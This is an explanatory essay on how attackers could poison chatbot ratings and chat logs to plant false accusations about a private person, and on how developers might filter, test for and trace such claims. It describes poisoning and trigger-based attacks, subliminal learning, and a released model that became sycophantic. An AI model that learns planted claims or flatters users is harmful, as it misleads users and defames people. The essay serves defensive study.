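Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of a chatbot targeted by a hostile crowd. Microsoft released it on Twitter and other services in March 2016, and within a day it was posting praise of Hitler. According to CNN (2016), Microsoft called this a "coordinated attack". CNN also reports that Tay would repeat anything after a user typed "repeat after me". Posts made that way are not evidence that users corrupted the model through training, although people often cite Tay as an example of this.

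Some of Tay's other posts are harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The report attributes the reply to language Tay had picked up from trolls. That explanation is plausible, but the report doesn't establish that anyone had taught Tay this claim about Gervais, or that Microsoft had retrained Tay on users' messages.

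### Copies and rewordings

A developer can compare the remaining logs and keep one copy of any that are nearly identical. Programs commonly do this by counting the short word sequences that two texts share. This would catch someone who pasted the same conversation into 200 accounts, while discarding little from honest users.

Removing copies would miss reworded claims. "A court convicted Tamsin Orrel of fraud in 2019" and "The surveyor Tamsin Orrel has a criminal record for defrauding clients" make much the same accusation but share no three-word sequence. Rewording may even help the attacker, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned far more from varied text than from repetition. The copies removed are therefore probably the examples least useful for planting a claim.

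The leaderboard paper proposes rejecting or giving less weight to prompts that someone has already used. It estimates that this would cost its attacker about $2.20 per new prompt, mostly because each one needs a new program to recognise the target model's answers. Someone defaming Orrel needs no such program and can have a chatbot reword a question almost for free.

A developer could instead group logs by meaning, for example by collecting every log that links Orrel's name to a crime. That would catch rewordings, but also honest discussion. If a court convicted a well-known politician, thousands of people would ask about it in the same week, and their chats would look much like a campaign. The developer could have a person review such groups, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the accusation was true.

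### Removing names

If a program replaces "Tamsin Orrel" with "[NAME]" throughout a log, training on that log can't directly link her to fraud. This may be the most useful filter for a private person, because it works even if nobody knows whether the accusation is true. It also works equally well whether the accusation comes from one account or 200. Microsoft says it removes names before training, and Anthropic says it will use tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data".

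Such a program can miss a misspelled name, a nickname or an indirect description. For example, a model that has learned Orrel's address from web text could identify her from "the woman who runs the surveying practice on Mill Lane". Removing the name from the user's message but not from the chatbot's answer would achieve very little, because instruction tuning usually trains the model to write only the answer.

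The program can replace a name with another realistic name or with a neutral marker. A realistic name makes the log read more naturally, but changing "Tamsin Orrel" to "Daniel Hale" in a claim about fraud could implicate every real Daniel Hale. A neutral marker avoids this.

The filter makes chatbots less knowledgeable for honest users. If a user corrects a mistake about a novelist, removing the novelist's name makes the correction useless. A developer could remove only the names of people who aren't public figures, but this would require a list of public figures and leave them exposed to false claims. The filter would also delete any chat in which Orrel corrected errors about herself.

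No one seems to have published a measurement of how much removing names from ratings and logs reduces planted claims. This filtering does not affect accusations that a model learns from web text unless the developer removes names there too.

### Checking accusations against sources

A developer who keeps names in the data could check rated answers against reliable sources before training on them. This works best for claims that someone has already documented. For example, if users upvote the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, a program can look up both heights.

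It can't check Orrel's innocence in the same way. The dozen web pages about her don't mention any convictions, but that doesn't prove she has none.

The developer could discard any accusation against a private person unless a court record or an established newspaper supports it. This rule would remove all 200 hostile ratings in the example, however many accounts they came from. It would also remove true statements about crimes that no accessible source covers. That loss seems acceptable for a chatbot, since it can still search for court records when somebody asks.

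The choice of sources matters because a checker that accepts any web page would accept an accusation that the attacker had posted the day before. Thomas Germain got a false claim about himself into chatbots' answers within a day by publishing one article on his own website. Even a good source can mislead the checker, because a newspaper's report on one Daniel Hale may seem to support an accusation against another.

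### Comparing users with trusted raters

Developers can also check how often each user's ratings agree with those of the trusted raters they employ. If a user keeps praising answers that the trusted raters consider bad, developers can give that user's other ratings less weight.

Comparing users' ratings with those of trusted raters catches careless and indiscriminately hostile users. It would miss someone who rates 95 answers honestly and upvotes five accusations against Orrel, because that person would almost always agree with the trusted raters. Trusted raters would also have to research Orrel before they could rate an answer about her correctly.

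Discarding people who seem unreliable can skew the data even when nobody is attacking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied inconsistent raters in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removal therefore did more than reduce random error. A developer who drops honest users for disagreeing with its staff could shift judgments in the same way.

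In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as an extra reward signal, one of the scores that training tries to raise. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

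The usual tests did not detect the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched anyway. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

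This is good evidence that OpenAI trained a released model on ratings, and that the ratings probably contributed to a change in its behaviour. But the ratings came from ordinary users with no common plan, and the change was in the model's general manner, so it doesn't show that a few hundred ratings could teach ChatGPT a fact about a surveyor. Sycophancy could still help an attacker indirectly, because a chatbot that agrees too readily is more likely to go along with an accusation, which gives the attacker an answer to upvote.

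OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Bursztein recommends similar checks for spam filters: testing every new version on a "golden dataset" of examples it must classify correctly, and comparing its output with the old version's. Either check could find a planted claim only if it included questions about the person the claim concerns. A developer could collect the names that appear in newly rated answers, ask both versions about them, and look for accusations that only the new version makes.

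### Detecting unusual examples

Some filters look for statistical signs of poisoning rather than checking what an example claims. Pathmanathan et al. (2025) tested several of these in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, using preference data in which they had swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs to make models behave harmfully.

With a trigger in the prompt, the attack worked when as few as 0.5% of the pairs were swapped, about 212 out of 42,537. The researchers chose these pairs by training a model on the clean data and using it to find the ones whose reversal would do the most damage. With randomly chosen pairs, they had to swap 4% or 5% for a similar effect. Without a trigger, the attack required swapping about 25% of the pairs, even when they were carefully chosen, which the researchers consider impractical. In our example, that would be 2,500 hostile ratings instead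 of 200. But the researchers were trying to cause harmful behaviour on every subject, so planting one claim about one person may take far fewer ratings.

They then tried detectors that had worked on images, with 5% of the pairs poisoned in the tests they illustrate:

- **Internal activity:** One method removes examples that stand out in the model's internal representation of the data. The poisoned pairs did not stand out.
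- **Effect on training:** Another groups examples by how they would adjust the model. The only groups made up mostly of poison contained between one and five pairs, too few to matter.
- **High loss:** Discarding the 10% of pairs that the model found hardest to fit missed most of the poison.
- **Low loss:** Discarding the pairs that were easiest to fit caught about 60% of the poison in the attack that used the most damaging pairs, but it worked poorly against randomly chosen pairs and another kind of selection.

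*SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier attack that got past conventional defences by reversing only 0.3% of preference labels. The results suggest that detectors like these are a poor substitute for researching individual claims, though they appeal to developers with millions of ratings because they don't require that research. However, none of these attacks planted a false statement about a person, and a group of examples that all accuse Orrel may be easier to spot than swapped labels on many subjects.

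### Data that is harmless on its own

A developer might also train a test model on a suspicious batch of data and see whether anything goes wrong. *Homeopathic Learning* gives a reason not to trust the result. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model trained on text from another copy of itself can pick up that copy's habits, even when the text has nothing to do with them. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so the training examples contained no German words.

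A fresh copy of Qwen trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. After training on the mixture, Qwen answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

Extra training alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contained both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so training couldn't separate their effects and mostly linked German to the lists. The clean examples showed that lists don't normally go with German, which left the name as the better clue. A simple formula describes how much of the habit passes to the new model:

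L = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ p + c ÷ (a + q × n))

p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task or to the name. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76.

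Poisoning can work without subliminal learning. In another test, the poison was 600 requests from Michael that the assistant answered with bird names no longer in use. Trained on these alone, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 modern bird names under other users' names raised this to 71.9%.

Even if a filter classifies every example correctly by its criteria, or a developer tests a whole batch and finds nothing wrong, the data may still have an effect once it joins the rest of the training set. Testing the full mixture would be safer but far more expensive, and the developer would still have to ask the right questions, since a test that didn't mention Michael would have found nothing.

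The research concerned traits, such as speaking German or adopting an old-fashioned style, rather than claims about people. An accusation against Orrel is easier to find than a hidden habit because people can read it in the log. When the researchers removed the names from every example, clean and poisoned, the rate of the German effect fell to zero in all nine versions they tried.

### Limiting influence during training

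If filtering misses some hostile ratings, the training program can still limit how much they change the model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. This resembles a user picking the false answer when a chatbot offers two.

For a simplified kind of model, they can calculate in advance how much reversing each pair would alter training, without knowing which pairs the attacker has reversed. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest possible effect. If the attacker has reversed at most K of the N pairs, each step of training differs from one on clean data by no more than

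D + K × s ÷ (N − K)

where D is the distortion from deleting good pairs and s is the largest possible effect of any pair that remains. With K = 200 and N = 10,000, K ÷ (N − K) is about 0.02. The method helps when a few pairs have much more influence than the others. If every pair had the same influence, deleting 200 would gain nothing.

Yang and colleagues tested trimming, which deletes suspect pairs, on 160,000 pairs from Reddit-based preference data after reversing 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. When the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs, trimming reduced a measure of how far the model had moved from one trained on clean data from 0.155 to 0.018. Giving suspect pairs less weight instead of deleting them reduced it to 0.064. Against an attacker with a specific target, combining trimming with a penalty for moving far from the starting model did only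 9.3% better than the penalty alone.

In smaller attacks, the defence could do more damage than the attack, because it deleted or downweighted honest ratings. The 2% in our example is well below the 20% to 30% at which the versions with the penalty outperformed ordinary DPO. The guarantee also fails if the attacker reverses more pairs than the developer allowed for, and it doesn't cover large language models.

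Those guarantees assume that the attacker chooses the poisoned ratings before training begins. A real attacker could try some ratings, wait for the next version of the chatbot, and change tactics. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the harm that such an attacker can do in the long run. Their assumptions are:

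- Each new piece of data has the same fixed probability, ε, of coming from the attacker.
- The attacker can see everything the learning program has done so far, and can choose each poisoned example accordingly.
- The attacker's examples must stay within set bounds, so no single one can be extreme.
- The learning program is simple. It estimates an average or draws a straight boundary between two classes.

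An attacker can shift a running average only by a limited amount. Suppose honest scores average 0, no score can exceed 1, and 2% of scores come from an attacker. The most the attacker can do is give 1 every time, which raises the long-run average to 0.02 regardless of timing. When a program learns a boundary between two classes, an example's effect depends on what the program has already learned. An adaptive attacker may then gain by choosing when to submit each example, so the certificate needs more complicated mathematics.

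Bose and colleagues also tested reward learning on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each request and answer into numbers, then trained a linear model to predict the scores. Some choices of learning rate and penalty left the model vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, while others gave much lower certificates. A developer could therefore use the method to choose safer settings before an attack.

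But a chatbot's reward model is usually a large neural network, and the researchers leave deep learning to future work. A limit on general error also gives Orrel little protection, since a reward model could score nearly every answer correctly and still favour the one that accuses her. The fixed probability ε is another weakness, because it nearly doubles if a campaign doubles its ratings while honest users rate as usual. The certificate therefore depends on account limits and on detecting linked accounts to keep hostile ratings rare.

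### What developers publish about their filters

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, this includes whether a dataset contains personal information and a description of any cleaning or processing. A developer could include its filters for ratings and logs in that description.

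OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents in response. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI briefly addresses each of the 12 required categories and Anthropic explains more, but neither company names the specific datasets it used. In a separate training notice, Anthropic acknowledges that its training data will incidentally contain personal information.

Developers have some reason to keep the details of their filters private. Taylor and colleagues decided against sorting Gmail's spam folder by how suspicious each message looked, because spammers could have used the order to test their messages. An attacker who knew that a chatbot's limit was five ratings per account would know how many accounts to open. But a developer could report how many hostile ratings its filters catch in tests, and how many honest ones they discard, without revealing the limit. No major chatbot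 developer seems to have published those figures, so Orrel cannot tell whether 200 ratings against her would be used in training.

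## Finding a planted claim and tracing it to its source

Some false examples will get past any filter, so a developer also has to check the finished model. The developer can test whether the model repeats a claim about Orrel, and try to trace the claim to the training text it came from. Testing works fairly well if the tester already suspects a particular claim. Tracing has worked well mainly in small experiments, and outsiders usually can't attempt it because the training data is secret.

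### Testing the model

There are three main ways to look for the claim, all with live search and saved memory turned off so that any accusation comes from the model's weights.

| Test | What it would ask about Orrel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Is "Orrel has a fraud conviction" likelier than "Orrel has no convictions"? | It can pick up a shift too small for clients to notice |
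| Open-ended | "What do you know about Tamsin Orrel?", many times over | It can miss an accusation that appears in few answers |
| Dependent task | "Which of these three surveyors should hold our deposit?" | A poor ranking may have nothing to do with fraud |

A developer who doesn't know whom a campaign has targeted can run a forced-choice test on thousands of names, because each test takes little compute. Open-ended tests are closer to what clients see, but they need many answers. If an average of one answer in 200 contains an accusation against Orrel, a tester who collects 100 answers has about a 61% chance of seeing no accusation. Dependent tasks resemble Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality.

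The results mean little without a comparison. Suppose a new model produces accusations of fraud against Orrel in 6 answers out of 100. That is alarming if the previous version produced none, but much less so if both versions produce accusations against invented surveyors just as often, because then the model is probably fabricating the crimes. An older version is an imperfect comparison, since the developer will have changed many other things. A model trained in exactly the same way, with true statements in place of the false ones, is a better comparison, but only researchers and developers can make one.

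### When the answer doesn't predict the decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, made such comparisons to test whether a model's direct answer about a fact predicts how it uses that fact. They gave eight models further training on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each targeted country. They trained matching models on the same number of true statements in the same positions.

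The models then played a game called Guess the Capital. A simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities on a board, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. Every city has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the pick. The program's rule is fixed, so its pick changes only if the model's answers do. The training data contained no text about the game.

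The table gives results for five of the eight models. "True" and "false" refer to the statements used in training.

| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly (false) | Chose the false capital in the game (true → false) | Chose the right capital in the game (true → false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
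| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

All eight models chose the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of the direct forced-choice questions, but their choices of it in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A tester who relied on the direct questions would have concluded that the false facts had completely replaced the true ones.

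The training also caused errors that don't look like the planted claim. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but choosing the false capital accounts for only 10.3 of them. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can end up choosing a third city. Similarly, a model that has partly learned an accusation against Orrel might give clients bad advice about her without mentioning fraud.

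Planted claims could also distort a model's decisions about facts it still got right on the direct test. When trained on 500 false statements per country, the two smallest Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct choice became the false capital in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on an average of about 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

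A pass or fail result doesn't show how strongly the model prefers the true statement. For the facts that passed in the smaller model, the true capital was about 98 million times as likely per token as the false one after truthful training, but only about 1.2 times as likely after false training. A developer should therefore record the size of the preference for each name and look for sudden drops, even where the true statement is still more likely.

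Passing also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer truthfully in free text. In three model families, some free-text answers gave the false capital even though the model scored the true one higher. Tian and Rizoiu found no cases where a model scored the false capital higher but answered with the true one.

Comparison with the matching models showed that narrow training of any kind, rather than the false content, caused most of Qwen3.5-9B's loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After training on false capitals, the model scored 4.39 points lower than it had at the start, but only 0.31 points lower than the model trained on true capitals.

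The experiments used very large amounts of false text. In the small Qwen models, false statements made up roughly a fifth to a third of the training tokens. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what tests can miss than of how much damage a few posts about Orrel would do.

### The number faded but the story stayed

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim that had circulated online. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, and had charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

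The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Each condition had three training runs, and each trained model answered 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and briefings, for a total of 36 answers per condition. In 15 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 answers after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to the ten prompts that didn't mention arson.

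Only 7 of the 15 false accounts included the number 183. Others had 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To separate the effect of the number from that of the wording, the researchers wrote passages that combined each number with each legal description. Each combination had 12 answers.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
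|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model learned the story from the wording of the texts and the exact figure from how many texts there were, almost independently. Suppose posts claim that Orrel stole £40,000 from a client in 2019. A tester who searches the model's answers for "£40,000" might find nothing, while clients read in those answers that she stole some other sum. Searching for any answer that links her to dishonesty would be safer.

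A model can repeat a planted number less often and still give answers that lead to more wrong decisions. Partway through training on the posts, the models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people police had charged with lighting fires. By the end, they did so in only 3. But when the researchers used the replies to decide whether the count exceeded 50 or 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because many replies had changed to 133. The posts weren't responsible for all of this, since wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68. The study covers only one story, and the number of answers claiming arrests varied between runs from 2 to 8 out of 12.

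When a prompt set out the correct legal categories, the claim of arrests disappeared from all 12 answers tested. Accurate search results may help users in the same way, but this is another reason to turn search off during a test, because an accurate page in the prompt could hide a false claim that remains in the weights.

### Retesting after a correction

Tian and Rizoiu's correction experiment suggests that after a developer trains a model on the truth to correct a false claim, asking the same question again is too weak a check of whether the correction worked.

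In one experiment, models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones were trained for another 2,048 steps on true statements. Afterward, they preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons but chose it in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cities. Models that had never learned the false capitals chose the right one in 88.4% of games after the same training.

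The old falsehood no longer explained the mistakes, since the corrected models chose the false capital on 25 of 825 boards. On 696 boards, the model favoured the truth in all five direct questions, but its answers still led the program to the wrong city. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost random, with yes given to 50.1% of the questions where yes was right and 49.0% of the others.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, with game accuracy falling from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. The severe result comes from three runs of small models. Each false capital in those runs was the real capital of another targeted country, which may have added to the confusion. In a separate experiment, further training on text that left out the targeted countries didn't help, and the number of prompts answered with a false capital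 rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

After correcting a claim about Orrel, a developer should retest the model on tasks that depend on the claim as well as on the direct question. The developer should also apply the same correction to a copy that never learned the claim, for comparison.

### Searching the training data

If the tests find an accusation, the next step is to search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, covering every stage of training, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

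The speed comes from an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. The tool works as follows:

1. From each position in the model's answer, it finds the longest stretch of text that also appears word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, since "one of the most" matches millions of pages.
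3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation, giving more weight to rare words.

The user can then see the original address of most web documents. The system runs on one server without graphics chips, though it needs 40 terabytes of fast storage. A commercial developer could build the same kind of index for its own data.

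The top document is often only loosely relevant. GPT-4o rated its relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. If a model wrote that "a court convicted Orrel of defrauding elderly clients", the longest match could easily be "of defrauding elderly clients", from a report about somebody else.

Exact search, like a filter that removes copies, misses reworded claims because two versions of an accusation may share no useful phrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measures the same weakness in computer code. After the researchers changed the names in snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival tool on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name broke a long match into short ones that many files contained. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom included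 a changed name.

Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document. The model may have learned it from other pages, or produced it by combining common words. A page containing the sentence "It is untrue that Tamsin Orrel was found guilty of fraud" would also match the accusation exactly. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or as evidence that it is true.

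Searching by meaning helps only somewhat when a claim has been reworded. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with paraphrases of them and decoys that kept an article's topic and style but removed or changed the relevant facts. The task was to find which article supported a model's answer. The best of 11 text-search methods placed a correct source in its top ten results 37.3% of the time. A ranking program trained on known pairs of answers and sources did so 52.2% of the time.

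An investigator who read ten documents per answer would therefore miss the source almost half the time, though these averages include questions that the researchers had disguised. A real training set also has billions of documents, but few would mention Orrel, so someone with access to the data could start by reading every page that names her.

### Estimating which examples caused an answer

Data attribution tries to estimate the effect of a training example directly. The ideal method would remove one example, retrain the model, and see whether its answer changed. Doing that for every example in a large training set is impossible, so researchers use influence functions to approximate the result:

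influence of example z on answer q = g(q) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

g(z) is the gradient for the example, a list of numbers describing how training on it would adjust each weight. g(q) is the same list for the answer under investigation. H describes how the effects of changing different weights interact, and H⁻¹ corrects for those interactions. The score is high if training on the example and training on the answer would push the weights in the same direction.

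Suppose a model has only two weights and we leave out H. If the gradient is (3, 1) for an accusation against Orrel and (2, 1) for a forum post, the post's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A football article with gradient (−1, 3) scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real models have billions of weights, so practical methods compress the gradients and approximate H.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores find the right text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that supported certain facts. For facts that the model knew only when those sentences were present, they checked whether the sentences were among the ten with the highest influence. At best, supporting sentences made up 35% of the top ten in one dataset and 26% in Wikipedia.

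Most of the rest were somewhat related to the fact. In the Wikipedia test, 66% of the top results from one leading method mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Someone investigating the claim about Orrel could likewise find harmless pages about her practice, or reports of other people's frauds. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

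A large campaign could make the scores even less useful. If 200 posts contain the same accusation, removing any one of them may change nothing, so a correct estimate of each post's effect could be close to zero even though removing all 200 might eliminate the claim. Sindlinger and colleagues list the failure to capture such group effects as a known problem with influence functions. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would improve the model, which is rarely true of large language models.

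Results can also be unstable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating one popular method with the same settings sometimes gave different results. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, both that method and the paper's proposed replacement performed poorly. Even small models require considerable computing time. Reproducing Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments would take about 730 hours on a high-end graphics chip, although they scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences.

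Attribution seems to work much better on small tuning sets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed 900 clean examples with 100 false ones, which replaced Canada with Korea, or the chemical symbol for silver with the one for sodium. Models trained on the mixture repeated the error on 78% to 87% of test questions, while clean models never did.

RepT compares both the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer and the change in that activity that would make the first word of the answer more likely, rather than changes to the weights. Of the 100 examples it ranked highest, 88% to 98% were false, depending on the model and the error, compared with 11% to 53% for the older methods. In a related test on a 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 22 minutes and the standard influence function took 20 hours.

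The task was easier than finding posts about Orrel, since a tenth of the data was false and every false example in a given test made the same substitution. But a developer could first use text search to collect a few thousand logs that mention her, then rank those by attribution. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives another reason to use both methods. Text search often beat attribution in earlier tests because the source and the question shared words, but attribution consistently did better once the researchers removed that overlap.

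Other investigators start from a user's complaint and trace the output back to its source. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes several methods for doing this with malicious code suggestions. One retrieves the files most likely to have caused the reported output, checks them, removes any poisoned ones, and repeats the search until the remaining files look harmless. Checking files for an accusation against Orrel would still require someone who knew the accusation was false.

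### Checking whether a post was in the training data

Orrel may already have found the malicious posts herself and want to know whether a developer trained on them. Membership inference tries to answer this from the model's behaviour. Training on a text usually makes it more probable, but some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the better methods compare the model with a reference model that didn't train on the text:

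score = average over all tokens of [log p(token | model) − log p(token | reference)]

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this unusually carefully in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and added one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

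Appearing once in the training data made each token of a document only about 2.2% more likely on average. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the test detected 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on. With an improved score, it detected 8.8%.

At this rate of false alarms, a positive result is nearly useless when few of the documents were in training. Suppose a developer trained on 200 of 100,000 posts. The basic test would correctly flag about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 998 of the other 99,800.

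Repetition makes detection much more likely. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one appearance to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each.

A collection is also much easier to detect than a single document, as long as there is a close reference. The table shows how many matched pairs the researchers needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used in training. The ranking score is the chance that a document from the training data scores higher than an unused one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

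| Reference model | Ranking score | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, without the added documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same recipe, with the data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Public version from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |

The best method scored 0.566 without a reference, and most outsiders who test a commercial model don't have one. They would also need the probability of every token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Orrel would have to pair each malicious post with a similar one that the developer definitely hadn't used.

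Training on similar documents can produce a false positive. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on many scientific papers, papers they had never inserted also became more probable. This shift was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. A high score for one post about Orrel might therefore mean that the model had trained on another post like it.

Documents inserted during the first sixth of the training run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Of the average effect that remained, 89% survived the full official recipe for tuning the model into a chatbot. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that membership inference works markedly better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, so a chat log used for instruction tuning may be easier to detect than a web page.

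### Marked test records

Someone who controls part of the data can make detection easier by marking it in advance. The simplest mark is a random string that appears nowhere else. If the string ends in a random ten-digit number, a model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing that number.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible kind of mark. The researchers altered fewer than 0.005% of a dataset's tokens so that a model pretrained on it would give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appeared in the data. The probability of getting their result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵, which makes it excellent evidence that someone trained on the dataset. The result also means that searching the training data can't find the source of every planted behaviour, because the text a model learns to write may not appear there.

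A developer could use marks to test its defences, for example by adding harmless facts about an invented person to a few chat logs and checking whether the next model repeats them. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of safety, since a filter might have removed those particular logs.

Orrel can't mark her enemy's posts, but the posts may contain accidental marks. If they claim that the "Westmere Commercial Court" convicted her, and no such court exists, a model that outputs that name with search turned off almost certainly learned it from those posts or copies of them. "Convicted of fraud" would be much weaker evidence because a model could easily generate that phrase without having seen the posts.

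### What a developer would need to have recorded

To answer "who taught the model this?", a developer would need records made before and during training:

- **Origin:** the address and date of each web page, and a label that groups chats and ratings from the same account without naming the user.
- **Changes:** the original version of any text that a filter edited or another model rewrote, and the name of any older model that generated training text.
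- **Use:** the stage at which the model trained on each text, how many times, and whether loss masking left any of it out.
- **Training state:** regular saved copies of the model, the order of the data, and the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

With these, a developer could do the reverse of what Banaei and colleagues did, by returning to a saved copy of the model and repeating the later training without the posts about Orrel. The developer could then repeat the same training with an equal number of unrelated posts removed instead. If the accusation disappeared only in the first run, that would be much stronger evidence that the posts caused it than any search result or influence score. Repeating a commercial model's whole pretraining to investigate one complaint would be far too expensive, so this would work best for claims that the model learned late in training.

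Keeping these records puts users' privacy at risk. A label that links one person's chats makes a campaign easier to trace, but also makes that person easier to identify if the records leak. Even complete records would lead only to an account or a web address. Investigators would need help from the website, and possibly a court, to find the person behind it and show that they knew the claim was false.

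### What outsiders can learn

Orrel can compare versions of a closed model even without access to its training data. Suppose the posts went up in March 2026. If the accusation against her appears in the output of a version whose training data ends in May, but not in that of one whose data ends in January, the timing supports the posts being the source. Finding a copy of the posts in Common Crawl would add support, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had kept them in the training data.

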